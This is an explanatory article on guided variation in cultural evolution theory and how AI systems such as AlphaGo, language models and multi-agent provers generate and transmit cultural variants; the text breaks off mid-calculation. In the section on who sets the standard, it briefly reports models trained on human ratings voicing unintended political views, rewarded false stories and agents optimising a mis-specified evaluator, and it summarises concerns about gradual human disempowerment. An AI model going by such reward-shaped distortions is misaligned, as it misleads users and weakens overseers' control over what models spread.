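# Guided variation in cultural evolution theory and the cultural variants that AI systems generate

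## What is guided variation, and how does it change a culture?

Guided variation is a process of cultural change in which people learn something from others, alter it based on their own experience, and pass on the altered version. The idea belongs to cultural evolution theory, which treats changes in beliefs, skills, tools and customs as an evolutionary process that runs alongside the genetic one. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson named the process. Their book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) devoted a chapter to it and supplied much of the mathematics that the field still uses. Boyd and Richerson developed the idea for people, but researchers now use the same vocabulary to study machine culture, meaning culture that machines mediate or generate.

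A farmer learns from her father to sow beans on 1 May. The date is a cultural variant, one version of an idea, skill, practice or artefact that people acquire from other people. She acquired it by social learning, which means learning by observing others or what they have made. After a few seasons, she sows one row early and finds that its crop weighs more. This is individual learning, or learning through one's own trial and error or reasoning. She settles on 28 April and teaches that date to her son, so he starts from her date rather than his grandfather's.

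The two kinds of learning are harder to separate than the example suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Cultural Evolution* (2007) points out that people who probe their surroundings alone still probe surroundings that other people have shaped. The farmer's field, seed and scales all come from other people's work. "Individual" describes where the new information came from (here, the beans in the early row) and does not imply that she learned in isolation.

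### A standard and an inheritance

Guided variation is the non-random change that people make to a cultural variant through individual learning before they pass it on. Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, reports that Boyd and Richerson use the term for individual learning combined with unbiased transmission. Transmission is unbiased when learners copy their parents, or people picked at random, without preferring any variant. This copying reproduces the previous generation's mix of variants, so all the change comes from what people do with a variant after they acquire it.

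For that change to have a direction, the learner needs a guiding standard for judging one variant better than another. The farmer's standard was yield. If she had cared most about avoiding physical strain in a busy month, the same trials might have moved the date into June. Henrich likewise defines a superior variant as one that brings higher payoffs relative to whatever people happen to want. Without any standard, variants still change, but only by accident. *Pursuing Darwin's curious parallel* (Mesoudi, 2017), a review of the field, lists such accidents separately from guided variation. People misperceive what they copy, which resembles random mutation, and some variants, such as first names, become more or less common by chance alone.

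The second requirement is that somebody inherits what the learner found out. For this reason, writers call guided variation Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that animals pass on to their young the changes they acquire during life. In *Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi (2011) describes new genetic variation as blind with respect to fitness, meaning that a helpful mutation is no more likely to arise when the organism needs it. The farmer's new date, however, arose because it served her purpose, and her son inherited it without having to work it out himself. The resemblance to Lamarck ends there, because the farmer changed nobody's genes. Mesoudi recounts that some nineteenth-century theorists did suppose that words and artefacts entered the germ line through repeated use. Guided variation is one of the few entries with no genetic counterpart in his table of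 parallels between genetic and cultural evolution.

This kind of inheritance is rarer than it seems. In *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, Boyd and Richerson (1996) imagine an early hominid who learns to strike useful flakes from a stone. Companions who spend time near her, and so near the right stones, may discover flaking for themselves. The habit can persist in the group for generations, but if one individual finds a better technique, the improvement is lost when she dies because every newcomer starts from scratch. Such a group has a tradition and plenty of individual learning, but no real guided variation. Improvements accumulate only where learners can watch the improved technique and begin from it.

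### A simplified model

A simplified model shows how much the inheritance matters. It uses the equation for a continuous trait from the 1996 paper but leaves out the genetic part and the changing environment. The paper does not use the term "guided variation", but it describes the same sequence of imitating, adjusting and being imitated.

Let x be the value that a learner inherits, such as a sowing date expressed on a scale from 0 to 100, and let H be the optimum, the best value by the learner's standard. Individual learning moves her a fraction a of the way from x to H, so the value she ends with, and passes on, is

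x′ = (1 − a)x + aH.

Suppose a = 0.1, H = 100, and everybody starts at 0. The first generation ends at 10. The second inherits 10, moves a tenth of the remaining 90 points, and ends at 19. The third ends at 27.1. After n generations, the population mean is 100 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). It reaches about 65 after ten generations and 88 after twenty, although no single learner moves more than ten points.

If people learned in the same way but inherited nothing, every generation would start at 0 and end at 10. With inheritance, the tenth generation ends at 65, and the difference is due to what earlier generations passed on.

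The same numbers illustrate why Boyd and Richerson expect the capacity to imitate to be rare in nature. A lone imitator among animals that all start from 0 can copy only a value of 10, and ends at 19. In a population that has been accumulating improvements for ten generations, the same imitator ends near 69. Because the capacity is very useful once others have it but much less useful before, it may never spread by natural selection if it lowers fitness in other ways.

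The model has no built-in tendency toward truth, health or survival, because the learners' standard determines H. If they judge by comfort and 40 is the most comfortable value, the population will settle at 40. Despite its name, guided variation makes people more alike when they all learn toward the same H. Differences between individuals and the distance to H both shrink by a tenth each generation. Variety survives in this model only if learners differ in their standards or circumstances, or make mistakes.

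In the full version of the model, the environment changes at random, and the optimum moves with it. Boyd and Richerson find that a population of imitators spends most of its time near the current optimum if it adapts faster than the environment changes. If the climate changed faster than the population learned, people would keep inheriting dates that suited their grandparents' climate.

### Making variants and sorting them

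People do not copy at random, of course. Biased transmission is the preferential copying of some existing variants, or some people, over others. Henrich distinguishes three forms. Under direct bias something about the variant itself appeals to learners, under prestige bias they copy whoever is successful or admired, and under conformist bias they copy the majority. (A separate line of theory, cultural attraction, starts from the tendency of variants to be reconstructed in similar directions each time they are passed on.)

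The difference from guided variation is sharpest for a trait with just two variants. Henrich's example is a farmer who grows wheat variety A and sows a small patch of variety B. If B outyields A by more than some threshold, she switches; if the result is inconclusive, she stays with what she has. Let p be the share of farmers who already grow the better variety, and let a now stand for the chance that a farmer's own trial persuades her to switch to it. If trials never mislead anyone, the share grows each round by

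a(1 − p),

because everyone who has not yet switched may do so on her own evidence. Under biased transmission a farmer must first meet somebody who grows the better variety. With B as the strength of the preference for it, the growth is

Bp(1 − p).

The additional p makes all the difference, as the figures for a = B = 0.1 show.

| Share already using the better variant (p) | Growth by guided variation | Growth by biased transmission |
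|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.00099 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

When one farmer in a hundred has the better variety, guided variation spreads it a hundred times faster than biased transmission. From there, more than half of farmers have it after seven rounds of guided variation, compared with almost fifty rounds of biased transmission. Once nearly everyone has it, the two processes spread it at about the same rate.

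The most important difference, in the table's first row, is that guided variation can introduce a variant that nobody has, while biased transmission can only select among variants already present. Even farmers who strongly prefer a better sowing date can't copy it from a village where no one uses it. But the equation assumes that learners can reach the new variant by their own efforts. If no individual can, a is zero. The continuous model shows that a variant can come within reach over generations, since a value of 65 was out of reach for the first generation but an easy step for the tenth.

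Mistakes shift the comparison against guided variation. If trials sometimes mislead, so that a farmer abandons the better variety with probability m, that variety's share levels off at a/(a + m). With a = 0.1 and m = 0.02, that is 83 per cent. When farmers switch on slight evidence, the better variety spreads faster but levels off at a lower share, a trade-off between speed and accuracy that Henrich points out. By contrast, a steady copying bias toward the better variant eventually spreads it to everyone.

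### Reading the process from adoption curves

The relative importance of the two processes in real societies matters to social science well beyond this field, because many anthropologists and economists write as if guided variation explained all cultural change, with people weighing costs and benefits and tradition only preserving their conclusions. To test this view without collecting new field data, Henrich compared the curves his equations generate with the curves that researchers on the diffusion of innovations had been drawing for decades, in a literature of more than 3,000 studies.

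Under guided variation, adoption grows fastest in the first round and then slows, so the cumulative curve rises steeply and flattens out. Henrich calls this an R-curve. Under biased transmission, adoption grows slowly at first, fastest when half the population has adopted, and then slowly again, which produces an S-curve. The great majority of recorded curves are S-shaped. In two Iowa farming communities, for example, hybrid corn took nine years to reach a fifth of the farmers and only six more to reach 99 per cent. R-curves are uncommon but do occur, for instance among doctors who worked in isolation and adopted the antibiotic tetracycline.

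People learn in both ways, so Henrich also combined the equations. If people use the two equally often, an S-curve appears only when the copying bias B exceeds the probability that a person's own evidence is conclusive. In the table's example both are 0.1, so the result would still be an R-curve. He then let individuals differ in how readily they adopt new things, which is a popular explanation of the S-shape, but this did not produce an S-curve. He concluded that biased transmission is the main force in the spread of new behaviour.

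The curves alone probably can't support so strong a claim. Henrich concedes that other formulations of individual learning could generate S-curves, and one is easy to construct. His equation gives every farmer fresh evidence about the new seed each season, however few of her neighbours grow it. If she could instead test only seed that a neighbour already grows and will share, her chance of running a trial would rise with p. Growth would then be proportional to p(1 − p), and adoption would follow an S-curve even though every farmer decided by her own harvest. An S-curve is therefore good evidence that adoption depends on how many others have adopted, but weaker evidence about why it does.

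The better evidence for preferential copying comes from cases where people copied against their own interest or made the same choice as their neighbours. Small farmers in the Netherlands adopted the methods of prestigious large-scale farmers even when those methods clearly did not suit small farms. In rural Korea, where a government campaign promoted several contraceptives equally, some whole villages settled on the pill and others on the IUD. If people had chosen by trying the methods independently, their choices would be unlikely to divide by village.

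Adoption curves also show little about where innovations come from, because a curve begins when somebody already has the innovation, and the literature mostly records innovations that succeeded. Henrich's result therefore bears on how hybrid corn spread, but hardly at all on how it was created. Biased transmission could explain every curve in the literature and still depend on individual learning to produce the things people copy. A later paper, *The cultural evolution of technology*, attributes complex tools to both individual learning and biased copying across whole populations.

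### Reading it from arrowheads

Archaeologists have also looked for evidence in how the features of an artefact vary together. Around 1,350 years ago the bow and arrow replaced the atlatl, a spear-throwing stick, across the Great Basin of the western United States. Bettinger and Eerkens (1999), in *Point Typologies, Cultural Transmission, and the Spread of Bow-and-Arrow Technology*, compared stone points from two areas of the Basin. In central Nevada the dimensions of arrow points tend to vary together. The correlation between basal width and weight, for example, is 0.80 there, compared with 0.14 in eastern California.

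They explained the contrast by how each population had acquired the bow. If Nevadans copied the complete design of one successful hunter, length, width and weight would have been passed on together. Boyd and Richerson call this indirect bias, in which people adopt every feature of a variant because the person they copy it from is successful. If Californians picked up the general idea and then experimented with each dimension separately, the dimensions would no longer have varied together, as expected under guided variation. Less contact between the cultures may have left the Californians with more to work out for themselves.

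The inference is ingenious, but the data are less consistent than the summary suggests. Of the 36 pairs of measurements in the published comparison, nine are significantly more strongly correlated in Nevada. Length and weight are closely correlated in both places, and basal width and neck width are slightly more closely correlated in California. No one can now observe how the hunters learned, and differences in stone, prey or repair could presumably weaken correlations too.

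In *The Cultural Transmission of Great Basin Projectile-Point Technology I*, Mesoudi and O'Brien (2008) therefore recreated the two processes in a laboratory with students at the University of Missouri. Each player designed a virtual arrowhead by choosing its length, width, thickness, shape and colour, then "hunted" with it and received a score in calories, which a hidden formula set. Length, width and thickness each had one best value and a second-best value worth two-thirds as much, with poorer scores in between. Colour made no difference.

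A season consisted of thirty hunts. For the first, players had to copy the design of one of six earlier players, whose final scores they could see. Between 76 and 88 per cent of them, depending on the season, copied the highest scorer. From the second hunt to the twenty-fifth, they worked alone and could change whatever they liked. After the first hunt, 25 of the 30 correlations between features (ten pairs in each of three seasons) were statistically significant, allowing for the number of tests, but none was significant after the twenty-fifth. In the first season, the correlation between length and thickness fell from 0.996 to practically zero.

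The experiment shows that wholesale copying followed by individual tinkering can produce the pattern that Bettinger and Eerkens saw in the stone points. This makes their account more credible without establishing it. The players had to copy at the start and saw nothing about the earlier players except their scores, and Mesoudi and O'Brien call the outcome to some extent unsurprising. Mesoudi has since listed more general weaknesses of such tasks, including short time spans, low stakes and the assumption that people today behave like people in the past. Another limitation is that nobody inherited anyone else's improvements during the long middle phase, so the experiment captures a single round of guided variation and not the accumulation over generations that makes the process powerful.

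The experiment's most useful result may be a general one about how people improve a design, alone and in groups. Players on their own typically changed one feature at a time, by about five points on a hundred-point scale, and kept the changes that raised their score. This is guided learning in its simplest form. Its weakness is that a player who starts near the second-best length settles there, because every small change from it lowers the score. In the last five hunts, players in the larger groups could look at one another's designs. Those in groups of six had scored about the same as people playing alone over the previous five hunts, but now scored significantly higher because they switched from second-best values to the best ones anyone in the group had found. The advantage was largest in the season when players lost calories for changing a design. Players looked at others' designs only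 once or twice a season on average, although looking carried no penalty and they could have done it five times.

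## In what sense do AI systems produce guided variation?

A player in the arrowhead experiment had thirty hunts a season to improve a design, while a computer program can make millions of attempts. This difference in scale matters a good deal in *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), the main account of how AI systems add to culture. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that people and machines both create variation through random exploration, guided exploration, and recombining what already exists.

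Exploration is guided when the learner uses a model of the problem, which Brinkmann and colleagues call a policy, to choose what to try next. Their human example, similar to the farmer and her beans, is Mesoamerican skywatchers who used astronomy to work out when to plant. In an AI system, the policy is usually a neural network, which nobody has to write out. Experience updates the network, which then selects actions that produce new experience. Because machines can repeat this cycle so often, Brinkmann and colleagues expect them to produce some "culturally alien" traits, solutions that human tradition would have been unlikely to reach.

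They cite Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book for its account of social learning but do not use the term "guided variation". Nobody else appears to have applied the term to AI systems. The nearest use is in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, which attributes guided variation to people but not to machines. In an experiment it reports, people and simple bots combined items to invent artefacts, and people working alone outperformed whole groups of bots by a factor of two. The bots searched at random, whereas people could reason about which combinations were likely to be useful. On their first trial, 60 people working alone tried only 20 of the 209 possible combinations. The closest parallel in recent work on AI is *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), which uses the older word "Lamarckian" for systems that pass on what they have learned.

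Describing AI systems in terms of guided variation is therefore an interpretation, and it looks easier than it is because "guided variation" and "guided exploration" share a word. Guided variation requires an inherited variant, whereas guided exploration can start from nothing. Guided variation also requires a learner who alters the variant by trial or reasoning, a standard for judging the alteration, and somebody who receives the result. AI systems differ in which of these four things they have.

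### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, has all four. It first learned to reproduce human moves from a large database of human games. It then played against itself, trying moves that looked promising but uncertain and learning from whether they led to a win. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. Its 37th move in the second game astonished experts, and AlphaGo itself had estimated the probability that a human would play it at one in 10,000. The program thus had a model of inherited practice and departed from it, probably because of what it had learned in self-play. Human players have since adopted some of its strategies, so the altered variant was also passed on.

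AlphaGo Zero, its successor, used no human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, rediscovered strategies that people already knew and then surpassed them. It had no inherited strategy to alter, so individual discovery describes its learning better than guided variation does.

The simplified model of guided variation shows why the missing inheritance did so little harm. A learner's starting point matters a great deal when she covers only a tenth of the distance to the optimum, but very little when she covers 99% of it. With a = 0.99, a learner who starts at 0 ends at 99, and one who starts at 65 ends at 99.65. People inherit strategies because no one lives long enough to play millions of games. Brinkmann and colleagues add that inheritance also confines innovation to the neighbourhood of what earlier generations did. The simplified model leaves this out because it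 has a single optimum, but the arrowhead players had the same problem when they started near a second-best length and stayed there.

AlphaGo Zero still depended on human culture, because people invented the board, the rules and the goal of winning. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) describe the Go programs as searching under a "human-defined objective" in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*. They also point to AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins far better than people can. Scientists use its predictions but have not acquired new intuitions about protein folding from it. Because the skill stays in the network, later scientists who inherit the tool cannot improve on the skill in the way that the farmer's son could improve on her date.

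Recombination fits the concept less well. The standard example is an image of an armchair in the shape of an avocado, which OpenAI's image generator DALL·E produced on request. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of chair to illustrate its claim that generative systems have begun to act as "independent sources of innovation". "Independent" seems too strong here, because a person thought of the chair and a person decides which of several hundred versions is worth keeping. If that person revises the request after seeing the results, the person and the system produce guided variation together, since the system makes the alterations that the person judges.

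### Does a language model learn when it rewrites?

Large language models (LLMs), which developers train on enormous amounts of text to produce more text, are harder to classify. They inherit more human culture than any person could, and they alter what they reproduce. Whether those alterations count as guided variation depends on a question that cultural evolution researchers were already disputing before LLMs existed.

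Cultural attraction is the tendency of people to reconstruct variants in similar directions. For example, storytellers do not repeat *Cinderella* word for word, but the pumpkin coach keeps reappearing, perhaps because it is easy to remember. In *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) distinguish a broad sense of attraction, which covers every kind of directional change, from a narrow sense, which covers only the changes that individuals make to a variant. They write that narrow attraction "seems identical" to guided variation, since neither depends on a choice among existing variants.

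Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, disagrees. He reads Boyd and Richerson's model as assigning innovation to individual learning and preservation to social learning, as though these were separate faculties and more of one meant less of the other. He thinks the same mental processes do both, and gives the example of medieval monks copying manuscripts. Many of the errors that scholars find in these manuscripts began as corrections. A monk who saw an apparent slip repaired it using his knowledge of the language, which came from texts he had already read. The same process sometimes restored the original and sometimes corrupted it.

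Morin also compares transmission to a faulty photocopier that makes each copy slightly darker. Copies of copies eventually turn black, and the machine then appears to work perfectly because it reproduces a black sheet exactly. A stable tradition therefore doesn't prove that copying is faithful.

Researchers have since run the equivalent test on LLMs using transmission chains, in which each participant works from what the previous one passed on. The first well-known study, *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023), used material from earlier studies of people to test ChatGPT-3 in five experiments, one for each kind of content that people are known to favour. They report that the model showed the same preferences, for content that was social, negative, threatening, consistent with gender stereotypes or biologically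 counterintuitive. They infer that such content is common in the training data. If so, the model inherited the direction of its changes from that data.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured the pull itself. They passed 20 human texts through chains of 50 steps, using six models and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. For each property of a text, such as its length or toxicity, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value y from the initial value x:

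y = c + bx.

If b lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text toward c/(1 − b), which Perez and colleagues call the position of the attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 − b. Every combination of model, instruction and property had such an attractor. Attractors were strongest when the models continued a text, the least constrained task, and weakest when they only had to rephrase it.

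This is the equation for guided variation in different notation. With b = 1 − a and c = aH, it becomes x′ = (1 − a)x + aH, where the optimum H is the attractor's position and a is its strength. Acerbi and Mesoudi's view that the two processes are identical is therefore mathematically correct, at least in this simple case. Because the equations are the same, no record of how texts change along a chain can show which process is at work, and finding out requires examining what pulls the texts towards the attractor.

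Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) show this fairly clearly in *Lost Before Translation*. They ran Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash in chains of 100 steps, asking it at each step to share the important parts of a message with the next AI agent. In one experiment, they wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, with the same facts but different degrees of confidence. On a scale from 0 (very hedged) to 10 (absolutely certain), the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, the average score across 100 chains was close to 4.4 for every version.

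Another experiment tracked 26 details of a news article about library renovations. About nine survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, while quotations and expressions of doubt usually disappeared within a few steps. This is weaker evidence of a pull than the sweetener texts, because the instruction asked for "the important parts", which invites the model to cut. Nothing in the instruction for the sweetener texts asked for moderate confidence.

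However, nothing in these chains learns. The model's parameters stay fixed, it keeps no memory of earlier steps, and it gets no feedback on whether a change was an improvement. If the farmer had never weighed a crop, but everyone in her family tended to misremember dates as slightly closer to the first of the month, the sowing date would have moved steadily in one direction without anyone learning anything. Cultural attraction is therefore a better description than guided variation of a model that rewrites text. Morin's photocopier is a close analogy, since the versions that started nearest to 4.4 changed least.

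Retraining a model on generated text adds learning but still no test of the result. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes chains in which each generation of a model learns only from text that the previous one produced, without trying anything out. After ten generations, five runs with different random starting points had all approached much the same state, with regular word forms and a smaller range of constructions. The paper interprets that state as the model's implicit "prior" over language.

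The pull itself comes partly from earlier learning. Developers usually follow the first round of training with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to produce answers that people prefer. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after this stage and found that it moved the attractors for length and difficulty and strengthened the one for toxicity, which lies near zero. Learning against a standard had thus left a tendency that persisted after the learning stopped. The monks' habits of correction presumably had a similar origin. For LLMs, then, Morin seems to be right that individual and social learning cannot be neatly separated, because a model's ability to alter a text comes from other texts and other people's judgements.

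### When people choose among the results

Outside the laboratory, people decide which machine-written texts to keep and repeat. *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (Henrich and Boyd 2002) examines whether such choices can outweigh a strong attractor in human minds. In its model, each person's belief about the moon is a number x between 0 and 1, where 0 means the moon is a being with feelings and aims and 1 means it is a big rock. Mixed beliefs are awkward to hold, so a learner who observes one infers something closer to an extreme. If the observed belief is below a threshold m, the learner's belief moves a fraction β of the distance toward 0, and if it is above m, the learner's belief moves the same fraction of the distance toward 1. Others are slightly more likely to learn from people with higher values of x, with a probability proportional to 1 + sx.

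Henrich and Boyd ran simulations with β = 0.5, s = 0.05 and m = 0.6. Half the distance to an extreme disappears at every step, so after ten steps almost everybody is at 0 or 1. The only force left is the slight preference in copying, and the share p of people at 1 then grows each round by

sp(1 − p)/(1 + sp).

For small s, this is almost exactly the equation for biased transmission. If 40 per cent of people start on the side of the rock, their share, p, reaches 99 per cent after about a hundred rounds. The attractors determine which beliefs are available, and the much weaker preference determines which of them becomes common.

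The result depends on people preferring something that is an attractor. Acerbi and Mesoudi report an objection from the anthropologists Nicolas Claidière and Dan Sperber, who argue that if people most admired a mixed view of the moon, the population would still end up at one of the extremes. Acerbi and Mesoudi find this more convincing than the original conclusion, though they think experiments are needed to settle the balance between the two forces. The objection is somewhat relevant to LLMs, because Ghafouri and Ferrara found a single attractor for confidence, at a moderate level. Readers who preferred carefully hedged prose could keep choosing the most hedged version available, but if every version then went back through the same model, the text would tend to return toward moderate confidence each time.

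### From imitation to proof

In 2023, Brinkmann and colleagues sharply contrasted AlphaGo with the language models of the time, which they said "primarily learn to reproduce human cultural output". The contrast was based on two training methods that developers have since combined. Current models learn first from human text and then by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming.

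According to Lo and Zhao, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that a system of about 10,000 AI agents had produced a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In it, solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, break down in finite time under a smooth external force. The agents tried different formulations, shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. The search took about 88 hours, and the agents needed another 17 to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

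This comes closer to guided variation than anything else described so far. The agents inherited human mathematics through their training and one another's findings during the work. They altered what they received by reasoning and trial, they had a demanding standard, a valid proof, and each agent's improvement became the starting point for others. There was also some biased transmission, because the agents preferred to build on promising results. Lo and Zhao place the work alongside programs such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which an AI system proposes a change to computer code, tests it and builds on the versions that succeed. The share of progress that comes from good proposals, rather than from discarding bad ones, varies from case to case. Only the proposals count as guided variation. If they were random, as the bots' were, all the progress would have to come from testing.

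For mathematics, then, the 2023 description of language models as mainly reproducing human output is out of date. But a proof like this one is not necessarily "culturally alien", since a proof can answer a famous question by combining known techniques that no single mathematician had mastered. Brinkmann and colleagues had anticipated such recombination. In August 2026, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues still judged that most AI systems in education and research do not convey strategies entirely alien to human culture.

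It is also unclear who the learner is. The learner could be a single agent, the system of 10,000 agents, or the company that built the system and chose the problem. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, argue that AI systems are better understood as a distinct cultural and social technology than as humanlike minds. On that view, the learner in the Navier–Stokes case is an organisation using a powerful tool, and variants are inherited through its records as much as through any agent. The four requirements of guided variation can be met whether the learner is an agent or an organisation, but the choice affects whose standard we take to be guiding the process.

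### Who sets the standard

In Go, the rules set the standard for success, and neither the program nor its developer can change them. A proof checker is just as strict about validity, but it cannot tell an important theorem from a trivial one, so people still decide which problems deserve attention. Most of culture has no such fixed standard. For conversation, advice and stories, developers commonly rely on human raters, who compare a model's answers and reward the ones they prefer. Brinkmann and colleagues liken the raters to teachers, but warn that this training can go wrong. Some models trained this way express exaggerated political views that their developers did not intend, and raters may reward a false story because it suits human intuitions.

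In Lo and Zhao's model, each individual takes one of two actions, and only one of the actions succeeds in a given generation. A lineage grows fastest when the share of its members taking an action equals the probability that the action succeeds. Under Darwinian evolution, the population adapts only as individuals who already have the best behaviour multiply, which can take arbitrarily long if they are rare. Lamarckian learners can move toward the best behaviour even if nobody has it yet, which is the same advantage that guided variation has over biased transmission. Adaptation is faster still when agents generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best, provided that learning is effective enough.

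If the evaluation has the wrong target, however, generating more variants only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, and their measured performance improves all the way. Suppose that an action succeeds 70 per cent of the time but the evaluator rewards an even split. By Lo and Zhao's formula, the growth lost in each generation is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.08,

so that the lineage ends every generation about 8 per cent smaller than it could have been. Natural selection acts on real outcomes and can eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly.

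The corresponding check on culture has been that people live with the consequences of what they learn and pass on. The farmer judges a sowing date by a crop that she needs, and her son can judge it again. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that culture, like the economy and the state, has served human interests partly because it could not function without human participation. The paper expects this implicit safeguard to weaken as AI systems take over more of the work of producing and passing on ideas, even if no system ever seizes power and each step looks like an improvement. In terms of guided variation, the concern is that fewer of the learners who alter a variant would be people applying their own standards, and that standards fixed by a developer during training would set more of the direction of cultural change.

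## Do strategies discovered by AI last in human culture?

A strategy discovered by a machine becomes part of human culture only if people keep using it and passing it on after the machine stops demonstrating it. The first experiment on this question gave a discouraging result. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) recruited 177 people for a planning game and arranged their attempts in transmission chains of eight players.

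Each player saw six nodes joined by arrows and had 15 seconds to choose a route of eight moves. Each move added 140 or 20 points, or took away 20 or 100. Before choosing, the player watched the previous player's route and saw its score. In half of the 1,600 chains, the second player was an algorithm.

People who plan such routes tend to stop exploring any branch that begins with a large loss. In a pilot study, their choices fitted a model that discounts later rewards by 20 per cent with each further move, and by 45 per cent after a large loss. Brinkmann and colleagues gave the algorithm the opposite tendency, with a discount that is normally 50 per cent but falls to 5 per cent after a large loss. They also tuned it to play about as well as a person overall, so that it differed from people mainly in style. It had an advantage on the half of the networks where avoiding losses lowers the score.

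On those networks, the person who came straight after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than players with no algorithm before them. The next person gained about 13 points, which could have been due to chance, and later players gained nothing. When an algorithm's route and a person's route had the same score, the next player copied about 17 per cent fewer of the algorithm's moves. Players didn't know which routes came from the algorithm, so distrust of machines cannot explain this. They also copied other people's routes less when those routes included more large losses, so they seem to have disliked the losses themselves.

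### A choice of whom to copy

Each player in the 2022 chains had only one predecessor, so once somebody dropped the algorithm's route, no later player could see it. In a larger experiment, published in *Nature Communications* in August 2026, Brinkmann and colleagues let learners choose whom to copy and gave the machines a much bigger advantage.

In the new game, a player made ten moves through a network of 12 positions. Each move was worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points, and the player could see only the moves available from the current position. To reach the 400-point moves, a player first had to make at least three moves that lost 50 points each. A cautious player who gained 200 points on every move could reach 2,000. A player who accepted three losses at the start and then gained 400 points seven times could reach 2,650.

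The better strategy looks worse for most of the game. It is 750 points behind after three moves and takes the lead only on the seventh. A player who accepts one or two losses and then turns back never reaches a 400-point move, so small experiments don't reveal the reward. The arrowhead players who stayed near a second-best length had much the same problem.

The machine players learned by reinforcement learning and could see no further ahead than people. Like people, they settled on the cautious strategy at first, but they found the better strategy by playing 20,000 practice games on 1,000 networks in about five minutes. People in the first generation practised on six networks in the same time.

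The 1,155 participants formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, and all later players were human. From the second generation on, each learner saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Learners knew that some of these players might be machines, but not which. They watched the chosen player's moves on four networks, repeated them, and tried each network themselves. Then they played four new networks for the next generation to learn from. No participant met the same network twice, so they had to work out the general rule rather than memorise a route.

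Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, one discovered the strategy unaided, and four others learned it from that person. In every mixed population, at least one person used the strategy in the generation after the machines. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, it also survived in every later generation. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the study, reported the same counts a year earlier.

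In the generation after the machines, 90 per cent of learners in the mixed populations chose a machine to copy, compared with the 37.5 per cent expected by chance. By the last generation, everyone in these populations had a line of teachers that began with a machine. Many also understood the strategy. When asked to describe their strategy in writing, about 30 to 50 per cent of people in each generation mentioned accepting losses on purpose. Later players never saw these descriptions, so each generation had to infer the idea from the moves.

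Nine of 15 populations still had the strategy at the end, but its survival was fragile. A population counted as keeping it if its best player in each generation averaged more than 2,000 points, so one person per generation was enough. The mixed populations' lead over the human-only ones was about 405 points in the generation after the machines and 229 points three generations later, although both estimates are imprecise. If populations kept losing the strategy at the same average rate, only about one in ten would still have it after ten more generations. Larger populations would probably keep it longer, since more people would have to drop it before it disappeared.

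The difference from the 2022 result is probably due partly to the choice of teachers, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. The later experiment also had three machines instead of one, a far larger reward for the unattractive strategy, and more time to study each demonstration.

### Three conditions

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery can have a lasting effect on human culture under three conditions. People must be unlikely to find it themselves, because otherwise the machine adds nothing. They must be able to learn it and pass it on. They must also be able to see that it is better than what they already do.

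In pilot versions of the game, simple strategies failed the first condition because people found them without help from machines. Strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves failed the second because they were too hard to pass on. AlphaFold's ability to predict protein shapes meets the first condition but not the second. The 2022 algorithm arguably failed the third, because its advantage was small and its losses were easy to notice.

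Brinkmann and colleagues used the pilots to adjust the game until it was hard enough for people to miss the strategy but easy enough for them to learn it. The result of nine out of 15 is therefore evidence that machine discoveries can last under suitable conditions, but not an estimate of how often they last in general. They suggest that the range of suitable conditions may be relatively narrow.

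The published study includes a simulation that separates two reasons why machines find strategies that people miss: they make more attempts, and they are less biased against the better strategy. A simulated person makes ten attempts, each with a 1% chance of aiming at the better strategy. The most capable simulated machine makes 100,000 attempts and aims half of them at it. Each difference made the discovery more likely, but a discovery that was hard to pass on did not last, even if machines made it easily.

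### Why random copying loses the discovery

A different simulation in the preprint compared two ways of choosing a teacher. Its populations resembled those in the experiment, with five generations of eight agents and three machines in the first generation. When agents copied the highest scorer they could see, machines enabled populations to adopt strategies that people would rarely find. This effect disappeared when agents copied somebody at random.

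A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that three of eight agents hold the strategy, each attempt to copy it succeeds with probability 0.7, and nobody rediscovers it. Under random copying, a learner has a 3/8 chance of picking a holder and then a 0.7 chance of learning from one. Each generation therefore keeps, on average, 70 per cent of the previous generation's share, and after four rounds the expected share is

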